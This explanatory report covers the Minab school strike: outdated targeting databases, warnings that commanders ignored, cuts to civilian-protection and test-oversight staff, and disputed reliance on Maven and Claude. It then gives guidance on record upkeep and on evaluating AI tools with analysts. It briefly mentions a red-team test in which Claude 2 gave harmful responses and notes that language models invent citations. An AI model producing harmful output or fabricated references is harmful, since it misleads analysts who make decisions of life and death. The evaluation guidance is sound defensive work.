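The central database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases were never connected to the official one. The Decoder also reports that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and that GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The organisation could therefore have known about this kind of error by 2020 at the latest, so Minab counts as a recurrent failure even though the story includes no earlier strike on a school. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly and referred to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

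The late arrival of MARS is only part of the explanation, because the existing systems did give a warning. Yuan (2026), relaying a CNN report of 7 July for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, writes that MIDB and MARS both marked information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. Senior commanders went ahead anyway. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to a later CNN article on the website of the television station KEYT. This is compatible with the story of the lost note, because the commanders had only a general warning that the data were old, and the information that one of the buildings was a school was in another system.

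CNN's sources said that Pentagon leaders kept demanding targets in the last weeks before the war, so analysts updated the most threatening ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, were not updated. Ranking targets by threat is a sensible way to decide what to strike first, but a poor way to decide which records to check first, because it ignores the danger to civilians. Few people live near a missile launcher in the desert, whereas relying on an outdated record of a building in a town can kill a great many civilians, even if the building matters little to the enemy. The commanders could also have kept every unchecked entry off the first day's list, though with some military disadvantage.

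American doctrine includes a further, optional check called target vetting, in which analysts test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command, which ran the operation, asked for it. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not verified the target thoroughly. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

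### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected sites, such as hospitals, schools and mosques. An accurate list would have given planners a second chance to notice the school. In late 2022 Congress directed the creation of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose work included updating these lists. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told AP that the updates stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff. NPR had already reported in March (Michigan Public, 2026) that Hegseth "dramatically scaled back" the office soon after his appointment in 2025.

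The cuts went beyond one office. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) writes that the department had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and later eliminated their positions. The August 2022 plan behind these positions included instructions to use AI tools to lower the risk to civilians.

The cuts cannot have caused the original error. Bryant joined the office in 2024, when the analyst's note had already gone unused for about five years, and he said that people in the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date while he worked there. The cuts did remove people whose job was to find such errors, though nobody can say whether they would have reached Minab in time. One former Pentagon official therefore went too far in telling AP that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts.

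### The dispute over AI's part

In the first weeks many critics blamed AI, particularly the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite images, radar signals and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also identifies the unit best placed to attack a target and generates plans for the attack. Anthropic's language model Claude runs inside Maven and summarises documents. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

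Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, rejected this explanation on 18 March. They said the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, which planners choose in advance from a list compiled over decades, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. In their account, people had missed the changes in the images, missed public information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti thought an AI system would be unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer comparison of images or a simple internet search could have exposed it. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also attributed the strike to faulty historical data.

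Six months later Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon review that gave AI a larger share of the blame. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, which was published on or shortly before 20 September. The review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes, so Erfan's headline overstates the finding by naming only AI. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the review had been almost finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it back until after the 3 November elections. On 17 November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) still assessed the strike from "the available evidence".

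The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources denied that a machine had selected a school and labelled it a base. Overreliance is a different charge, and it could mean several things. Staff might have assumed that Maven would catch an outdated entry, accepted its ranking of targets without opening the file, or used it to prepare strikes faster than anyone could check them. Each problem would need a different fix, which is one reason the unpublished details matter.

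*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes the strongest case that AI played this kind of indirect role. It argues that AI amplified existing failures, though it did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. Crootof had argued much the same in April, adding that people place too much confidence in technical systems.

### Speed and volume

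Invented figures can illustrate how amplification could work. Suppose 2 per cent of the entries in a target database are wrong, and analysts have time to recheck 200 before a war begins. If the planners want 300 targets, 100 go unchecked and about 2 of those are wrong. If software lets the same planners prepare 1,000 targets, 800 go unchecked and about 16 of those are wrong. The list is just over three times as long but contains eight times as many uncorrected errors, because the software sped up planning but not checking.

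Some of the reported facts are consistent with this. According to Albergotti, Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, and an Airwars analysis found that its opening days involved more sites than those of other recent American or Israeli campaigns. CNN's sources said analysts did not have time to update everything.

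Other facts count against giving AI the main role. The compound was probably on the list long before Maven existed, and the analyst's note went astray in 2019. The target data for Syria were just as old, although that campaign was much slower. Most importantly, senior officials demanded more targets and commanders set the warnings aside, and they could have done both with an ordinary spreadsheet instead of AI. The volume of targets helps to explain why nobody caught the error at the end, but not how it got into the record or why it stayed there for so long.

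It is still unclear whether AI or the political timetable set the pace. The Pentagon could help answer this by calculating what share of the first day's targets analysts had rechecked and comparing it with the share in campaigns planned without Maven. If the share fell as the target lists grew, the argument about volume would be much stronger.

### Kunduz and Kabul

Two earlier American strikes, neither involving a list of thousands of targets, show that such errors do not require speed. In October 2015 a strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed at least 42 people. On 29 August 2021 a missile killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified their target. Crootof attributes both to confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous information as support for what one already believes. She believes AI would make that habit more dangerous by extending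 it to many more cases.

The comparison also shows the limits of good record-keeping. A hospital is a fixed building, so a current no-strike list can protect it if the list reaches the people who choose the target. The Kabul error concerned particular people on a particular day, so correcting a database of buildings would not have prevented it. Minab is the clearest failure of records among the three, since the organisation had held the correct information for years.

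Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. The figure counts incidents, not deaths. It also combines mistakes like the one in Kabul with those caused by outdated records, so it doesn't show how much harm better records would prevent. Still, it weakens the common assumption that civilians mostly die because they are near a correctly identified target. The researchers also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence might have produced both improvements, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that checking makes missions less successful.

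The Kabul case also differs from Minab in its aftermath. AP notes that the Defense Department accepted responsibility for the 2021 strike and gave details in less than a month. After Minab, lawmakers were still demanding the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). During such a delay, other users of the same databases cannot correct a fault that nobody has described to them.

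### What each record needs

The events in Minab point to a fairly simple upkeep procedure that a police force or small analytic unit could run without new software. The first step is to name an owner for every record. The owner should be a post rather than a person, so that the duty passes to whoever takes over the job when an analyst leaves. An agency that maintains a whole database is too large to be the owner, because someone must be able to answer a telephone call about one building.

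Each record also needs two dates that most databases run together: when somebody last reviewed it, and when the newest evidence behind it was collected. A reviewer who looks again at a seven-year-old photograph and confirms the label has brought the review up to date and learned nothing new about the building. The next review should therefore fall due a set time after the newest evidence, however recently someone opened the file. An entry for an invented building might look like this on 1 February 2026:

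| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Desk officer, coastal sites | Gives everyone a person to ask |
| Stated use | Naval storehouse | Sets out the claim that a reviewer must test |
| Newest evidence | Satellite image of 4 March 2025 | Shows how old the knowledge is |
| Last review | 10 January 2026 | Shows that someone looked, although with no newer image |
| Next review due | 4 March 2026 | Counts one year from the evidence |
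| Open corrections | One, filed 12 January 2026: "playground visible" | Warns every user until the owner answers |
| Copies | Map tool, target list, report archive | Lets the owner check that a change has arrived |

How often records should be rechecked depends on how quickly the facts change and how much harm an error would do. If 2 per cent of buildings of a certain type change use each year, about 2 per cent of their entries will be wrong one year after the last check, 13 per cent after seven years and 18 per cent after ten. Telephone numbers and home addresses change much faster than naval bases, so a police database may need checking every few weeks or months. An agency can estimate its own rate of change by rechecking a random sample of 100 or 200 old records.

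A manager should work out how much staff time the procedure will take before promising anything. Annual reviews of 10,000 records at two hours each take 20,000 hours, or about 13 full-time analysts. If the agency has only four, it should hold fewer records or review those that can do little harm less often. The worst choice is to keep the rule without doing the reviews, because users will trust records that nobody has checked. The analysts' posts are also easy to cut because the database doesn't look any different right after they leave.

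### Carrying a correction to every copy

An analyst who notices an error should be able to report it from whatever tool they are using, and the tool should attach the report to the official record, where other users will see it. The owner then has a fixed time, perhaps five working days, to accept or reject the report and give the analyst a reason. If the owner misses the deadline, the question goes to their superior. In Minab, this would have shown the word "school" to every later reviewer, even if the owner had never replied.

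Corrections should not overwrite the record automatically, because some will be wrong and an opponent who learned of the correction system could use it to hide a real base. Links between databases carry a similar risk, since they spread false entries as fast as true ones. Leaving the decision to the owner guards against both problems, provided that the disputed entry is visibly marked in the meantime.

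An accepted correction still has to reach every copy of the data. In the watchlist case, a nightly comparison of the two lists would have exposed the missed deletions by reporting every entry that appeared in only one. Corrections are harder to carry through documents. If an agency withdraws a report, a language model that searches the archive may still find later summaries that repeat its claims. Every summary should list the identifiers of the reports it draws on, so that a search for a report's identifier finds every summary that may need the same correction.

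### Blocking stale entries

The warnings in MIDB and MARS failed because commanders could proceed without dealing with them. A warning that appears on most of a country's entries also doesn't help a busy user pick out the dangerous ones. A block keeps any record that is past its review date or has an open correction off all lists for action until someone has checked it against newer evidence.

Some work cannot wait, and staff will learn to get around a block that allows no exceptions. A named senior officer should be able to lift the block for one record at a time, for a few days only, and with a written reason. Lifting it for a whole country at once would recreate the situation before Minab. The office that runs the database should count these exceptions every month. A sudden rise means either the intervals are too short or the organisation is taking more risk than it has admitted.

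Staff under pressure may also clear the block by entering today's date without reviewing any evidence. Requiring a link to the new evidence makes this harder, and a second analyst can check twenty refreshed records a month against the linked evidence.

In some settings the tool should still show a blocked record. If a border officer's screen hid a watchlist entry whenever its review was late, a dangerous traveller could pass because of a clerical delay. The tool should instead display the entry as unconfirmed and require the officer to call the entry's owner before detaining the traveller. Like hiding a blocked record, this prevents anyone from taking a drastic step based only on an old record.

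Software can help with the checking because it can go through 10,000 entries overnight, far more than any staff could. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review, and it would probably have flagged a school with its own entrance and a playground. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September 2026 that Central Command had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The software's alerts have to appear on the target record itself, with an owner who must answer them, because in 2019 the analyst's correct alert went to the wrong system.

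## Testing the tool together with its users

An agency can find out how well analysts will work with a new tool only by watching them use it on real cases before anyone relies on the results. Accurate records and a good contract don't show this. The test also produces a baseline, a record of performance under stated conditions, to compare later results with. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a run of errors six months later comes from a new fault or whether the tool has made such errors from the start.

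### Building a baseline

Suppose a police force wants a tool that picks out messages about weapons smuggling from the traffic it collects at a port. The force first has to define the task by stating what counts as a relevant message, what the analyst does with a flagged message, and how much time the analyst has.

The test cases should come from a random sample of recent messages, because those staff remember tend to be unusually clear. Relevant messages are rare and a random sample may contain none, so the testers add some from past investigations and record how many. They also need enough hard material, such as scanned handwriting, dialect and code words, to report a separate result for each kind. If analysts will use the tool at the end of a night shift, part of the test should take place then.

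Two experienced people then settle the right answer for each message without seeing the tool's output. For some intelligence questions, nobody can do this. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British defence research laboratory Dstl, distinguishes puzzles, such as where the enemy will attack, from mysteries, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years. Only puzzles have answers that someone can check. Testers can still check parts of the work on a mystery, such as whether every claim in a draft has a source, but a good score on those parts is little evidence that the final judgement is right.

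The written baseline should be detailed enough for someone who was not involved to repeat the test. It should record the model version and settings, the origin and dates of the cases, the proportions of relevant cases and of hard cases, the number and experience of the analysts, the time they had, and raw counts as well as percentages. The people who later monitor the tool, for example with control charts, will need these details to make valid comparisons with the baseline.

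### The tool, the analyst and the two together

Testers should measure the tool alone, analysts alone and analysts using the tool. In the smuggling example, the numbers of relevant messages found might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Type of message | Tool alone | Analysts alone | Analysts with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 154 of 160 | 141 of 160 | 155 of 160 |
| Scanned handwriting | 25 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
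| All | 179 of 200 | 175 of 200 | 183 of 200 |

Analysts with the tool do best over all the messages, but they find fewer of the handwritten ones with the tool than without it, perhaps because they have stopped reading what the tool does not flag. The test included only 40 handwritten messages, so the gap could be due to chance, and the force should test more of them before it decides. It also needs the same table for false flags.

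Results vary widely. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI. In all six settings, covering 8,723 readings, clinicians did better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone. In two of the six, the gain over the unaided clinician could have been due to chance. A hospital that compared only its clinicians with and without the AI would have missed that the AI did better alone. By contrast, on a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, the AI alone passed under 1 per cent of tasks, people alone 19 per cent and the two together 31 per cent.

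If a tool scores better alone than with an analyst, that is a reason to find out what analysts are changing and whether their changes help. It is not enough reason to remove them, because a rare error that would imprison an innocent person barely affects an average score, and that may be the kind of error analysts are best at catching.

Khosravi and Huo note that some clinicians saw the same case twice, so the first look may have influenced the second. Testers can avoid this by splitting the analysts into two groups. One group judges the odd-numbered messages with the tool and the even-numbered ones without it, and the other group does the reverse. Each message is judged twice, so 2,000 messages at three minutes per judgment take 200 hours, or 20 hours each for ten analysts.

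These comparisons ask a lot of a busy office. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists recruiting experts and designing a standard way for them to work with the AI among the main demands. Once there is a result for people alone, it adds, getting one for the AI alone takes very little extra work. Dstl's researchers found that few people in the military are free for controlled trials, that there may be too few participants for statistically significant results, and that usually nobody knows what would have happened if the analyst had decided differently. For urgent needs, they accept rougher and faster methods.

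These are reasons to keep the test small rather than skip it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) sensibly suggests using cheaper stand-ins for users while developers are still changing the tool, and real participants once it is close to deployment.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the force collects 100,000 messages, of which 100 matter. The tool finds 95 per cent of the messages that matter and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

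| | Matters | Does not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flags are right, or about one in 22. This happens even though nothing is wrong with the tool, because harmless messages so outnumber important ones that 2 per cent of the harmless messages is far more than 95 per cent of the important ones.

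At five minutes a flag, the reviewers need about 174 hours to review all the flags. A reviewer who rejected every flag unread would be right more than 95 per cent of the time. On any given morning, a reviewer has about a one in ten chance of seeing 50 false alarms before the first real find. Reviewers are therefore more likely to learn to dismiss the tool than to trust it too much, which is the usual worry. The danger is greater if their manager counts how many flags they close in an hour. Testers should measure the escape rate at the real workload, since reviewers who are careful with ten flags may not be careful with two hundred.

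The tool may still be worth having, because analysts read 22 messages for each important one with it and would read 1,000 without it. If the force wants fewer wasted checks, it should ask the supplier to reduce false flags rather than find more of the important messages. Finding all 100 important messages would raise the share of correct flags only to 4.8 per cent, whereas cutting the false-flag rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would raise it to 32 per cent.

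A test can hide this problem if too many of its messages matter. With 100 messages that matter and 100 that don't, the tool will produce about 95 correct flags and 2 false ones, so 98 per cent of its flags will be right. Testers can add relevant messages to measure how many the tool finds and how often it flags irrelevant ones, but they must then recalculate the share of correct flags for the mix that analysts will meet in practice. Analysts may also be more alert in a test where half the messages matter.

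### What an error-free test can show

A tool that makes no errors in a test may still make many in use. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) gives surgeons a formula by the statistician James Hanley, now known as the rule of three. If no errors occur in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit for the error rate is about 3/*n*.

If a tool errs with probability *p* on each case, the chance of *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the tool could still have an error rate of 1 per cent, or 100 errors in 10,000 uses. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers as 29 clean trials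 for a limit of 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent.

Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a risk of 0.4% to 12%.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 test messages come from 30 smuggling gangs, ten from each, the tool may get all ten right for the same reason. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 messages are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 2 per cent. Kaur warns that this is only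 an approximation.

A clean test result limits the likely errors in use only if the test cases resemble the real ones. Otherwise, the tool may fail on the material that the testers left out. Kaur compared two public collections of test prompts for language models with 9,089 queries from ordinary users and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Some of that gap is intentional, because the collections contain deliberate attacks, but an agency that borrows a public test should expect a similar mismatch.

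Each condition needs its own count of clean trials. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser sensors that detect objects, applies the minimum number separately to every condition. If the force spreads 300 clean trials evenly over three languages, the limit on the error rate for each language is 3 per cent. Lowering all three limits to 1 per cent would take 900 clean trials. The rule also fails if the testers overlook errors or the supplier changes the model after the test.

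The upper limit is not an estimate of the error rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, caution that a figure chosen to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. For example, an agency that treated 3/*n* as the measured rate might reject a good new tool merely because an older one had been through more trials. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the test result with whatever else is known about the likely rate.

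Testing cannot practically rule out very rare errors. Kaur calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59 per cent chance of passing a 520-case test without a failure. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1 in 100,000, the force would need about 300,000 clean trials. If an error that rare could kill someone, the agency has to restrict what the tool's output can lead to, because no affordable test will show that the tool is safe.

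### Maven's accuracy figures

A tool's average accuracy can hide much worse performance in some conditions. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven, a military analysis tool, correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent, according to Air Force Times.

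Maven was therefore much less accurate for a unit in the snow than for one under clear skies. If it was right 70 per cent of the time in good conditions and 30 per cent in bad ones, and three-quarters of the images were good, the average would be 60 per cent, which matches neither unit's experience. The published numbers also don't separate objects that Maven missed from objects it mislabelled, and they don't cover analysts working with Maven, which is how the military uses it.

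Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports a higher figure from earlier, about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and building types, a week into the first combat trials. The early version analysed video from one type of drone, so the two figures probably come from different material. Without a record of the conditions, nobody can compare them or conclude that Maven got worse.

In March 2026, after the Minab strike, Air Force Times was still quoting the 2024 figures, although the Pentagon had just made Maven an official programme and the system by then included Claude. The 2024 figures shouldn't be treated as a measure of the system's present accuracy.

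A tool's own confidence can be just as misleading. The same article describes an experimental Air Force targeting tool that was correct about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021 while rating its confidence at 90 per cent. The general who described it blamed the training data. Testers can catch this kind of overconfidence by checking whether nine in ten of the outputs that a tool marks as 90 per cent certain are right.

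### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine has the best public example of outsiders checking a vendor's figures. Epic Systems, whose records software more than half of US hospitals used, sold hospitals a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

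Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019 and got 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, yet missed two-thirds of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that 12 per cent of the alerts were right. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated in time.

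Much of the gap came from how success was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had answered a question of little use to a hospital.

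In a later study, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62 per cent for data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent for data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the data encoded the doctors' own suspicions. A tool that ranks suspects could likewise pass a test by giving high scores to people investigators have already opened a file on, so the test should use only data from before the investigators acted.

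Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system adjusts to its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's claim of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version outperformed the original at every site. In August 2025, however, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

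The results also confirm that when a condition is rare, most alerts for it can be false. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The site with the highest AUROC, 0.92, did not have the most reliable flags, because sepsis was much rarer there than at a site with an AUROC of 0.85. For sepsis within the next four hours, staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but could not make the remaining ones more accurate. The threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could have missed many patients or overwhelmed its staff with alerts.

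Because all four systems were already using the model, its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the second version in another health system for almost six months, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. Across 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the official definition of sepsis they applied. For predictions eight hours ahead, under one of those definitions, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where the patients are sickest.

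Most published studies still cover the older model. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. The review found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models and that it advises customers to validate locally.

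The case shows that a buyer has to ask how the vendor defined a correct answer and which data the model could see. It doesn't show that vendors' figures are generally false, since Epic's claim for the second version held up. A silent run is a good way for an intelligence or police unit to start, because it uses real cases in their real proportions and puts nobody at risk. It cannot show what analysts will do with the output, so the test with users has to follow.

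### When a test result looks wrong

Every test produces some results that don't fit. A tool that has been right 200 times gives an absurd answer, or one analyst scores far below the others. Nobody can tell whether such a result matters before finding out what caused it, so dismissing it as an outlier, though tempting, risks losing what is often the least harmful warning the agency will get.

The tester should first save the full record of the case, including the settings, and then run it again under the same conditions. One clean rerun proves little. Kaur discusses a test of Claude 2, an older language model, in which four prompts out of 328 drew responses more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and on one of the four the model misbehaved only about half the time. A tester needs 29 clean reruns to be 95 per cent confident that a fault affects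 fewer than one run in ten.

If the deviation doesn't return, it should stay in the log as unreproduced, and it should still count as a failure. Analysts in the field get one answer, not thirty. The next step is to classify what happened, under rules that the testers wrote before the test began. Kaur recommends registering the sampling plan and the decision criteria in advance for the same reason, to prevent people from reinterpreting the results once they have seen them. A log from the smuggling test might contain these entries:

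| What the tester saw | Thirty reruns | Class | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags a message about toy guns | Wrong in 4 | Tool error | Yes |
| The tool misses a plain offer to sell rifles | Right in all 30 | Unreproduced | Yes, and the entry stays open |
| The tool flags a message that the answer key lists as harmless, and both experts now agree with the tool | Same in all 30 | Error in the test | No, but the testers recheck the key |
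| An analyst accepts a flag without opening the message | Not applicable | Working practice | Yes, in the result for analysts with the tool |
| The network fails and the tool returns nothing | Not applicable | Outside fault | Separately, as lost service |

Testers should recheck the answer key on a random sample of the cases where it agrees with the tool, as well as on those where it disagrees. If they recheck only the disagreements, their corrections can raise the tool's measured accuracy but never lower it.

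Analysts' departures from procedure are also findings. If three of ten analysts skip a step while being watched, more will skip it later, and excluding their results would give a baseline for a procedure that analysts won't follow in practice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of specialists who score sleep recordings, reports one person whose results with the AI were well below the group's average and close to those of people working without it. Dropping that person would have made the AI look more dependable. Talking to them might have revealed that they ignored the AI or that it handled some recordings badly.

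Surprisingly good results deserve the same treatment. If the tool suddenly gets every handwritten message right, the supplier may have trained it on the test cases.

Some exclusions are legitimate if the testers state the reason and the number. Epic advises against relying on its second model during a patient's first hour if a routine blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. They reported that this removed 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Readers can therefore see that the published accuracy doesn't apply to those patients. Without this disclosure, a hospital might have assumed that the model covered everyone.

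Discarding a single error without reporting it can change a test's conclusion. With one error in 300 independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is about 1.6 per cent. If the tester discards the error, the limit falls to 1 per cent, and a tool that should have failed to meet a 1 per cent target appears to meet it. The safest practice is to publish the result with and without any excluded cases, and to have someone outside the test team approve each exclusion.

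### Pressure on testers

Testers seldom have to falsify anything to please a manager who wants the tool in service, because they can repeat the test until it passes. A tool with a true error rate of 1.5 per cent will pass a test that allows no errors in 100 cases about 22 per cent of the time. If the team may try three times with fresh cases and report only the best result, the tool will pass more than half the time. An announced launch date has a similar effect, because it makes a serious fault found in the last week an embarrassment instead of useful news.

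The usual protection is a test office that does not answer to the people buying or building the system. At the Pentagon this is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress requires and which oversees the armed services' tests of their own weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) put its previous staff at 94. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cut would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

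A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) listed 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but had left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, including programmes outside their expertise. The gap in oversight is widest in a fast-track route for new equipment. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes, and that its staff warned that the services could use the route to avoid legally required tests.

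The motive for the cuts is in dispute. A letter from Senator Warren's office, *Follow-up letter to the Department of Defense on weapons testing*, cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the planned missile shield. The department said the reason was efficiency. The effect on weapons is also unproven. Former officials told Defense One that the quality of DOT&E's second opinions might suffer but that safety might not, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations. GAO documents a loss of capacity. If that loss has let faults through, the evidence will be slow to appear because tests that nobody oversaw produce no oversight reports.

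A police force or a small analytic unit can't afford an office of this kind, but it can copy the arrangement. The lead tester should report to someone who is not responsible for delivering the tool, and should send the results directly to the person who approves its use, without the project manager editing them. The organisation should fix the test budget and the pass mark before the supplier delivers anything. The report should list every attempt, including the failed ones. If the senior officer deploys the tool despite failures, he or she should write down why and sign it.

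## Training analysts and checking the tool's output

Once a tool has passed its tests, most organisations rely on telling staff to check its output before using it. Whether analysts can do this depends on how much time they have, what the output looks like and how often it has been wrong before. Managers control much of this.

### Why an instruction to check often fails

A one-page summary of 40 reports on a port might contain 20 factual claims. If it takes three minutes to find and read the passage behind each one, a full check takes an hour. An analyst with 20 minutes will check only a few claims, probably the ones that look odd. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes specialists who tested a language model in inventive ways on questions from their own fields. Most, however, never checked its citations. The study suggests that they were short of time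 and did not know that models invent references.

People also defer to software more when its answer is harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. An analyst can confirm a date in seconds but may need a day to confirm who really owns a shipping company, so the claim about the owner is more likely to be accepted unchecked.

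Reviewers are used to spotting doubtful claims in a rushed human draft by the gaps and clumsy sentences that often appear where the writer was unsure. A language model's draft lacks these clues because the model writes an invented claim as smoothly as a true one. A citation makes the claim look checked, but it shows only that the model attached a document to the sentence.

A supervisor who receives only the finished draft has even less information to check, because nothing in the draft shows that the tool left out a report. To notice the omission, the supervisor would need the list of reports and time to open some of them.

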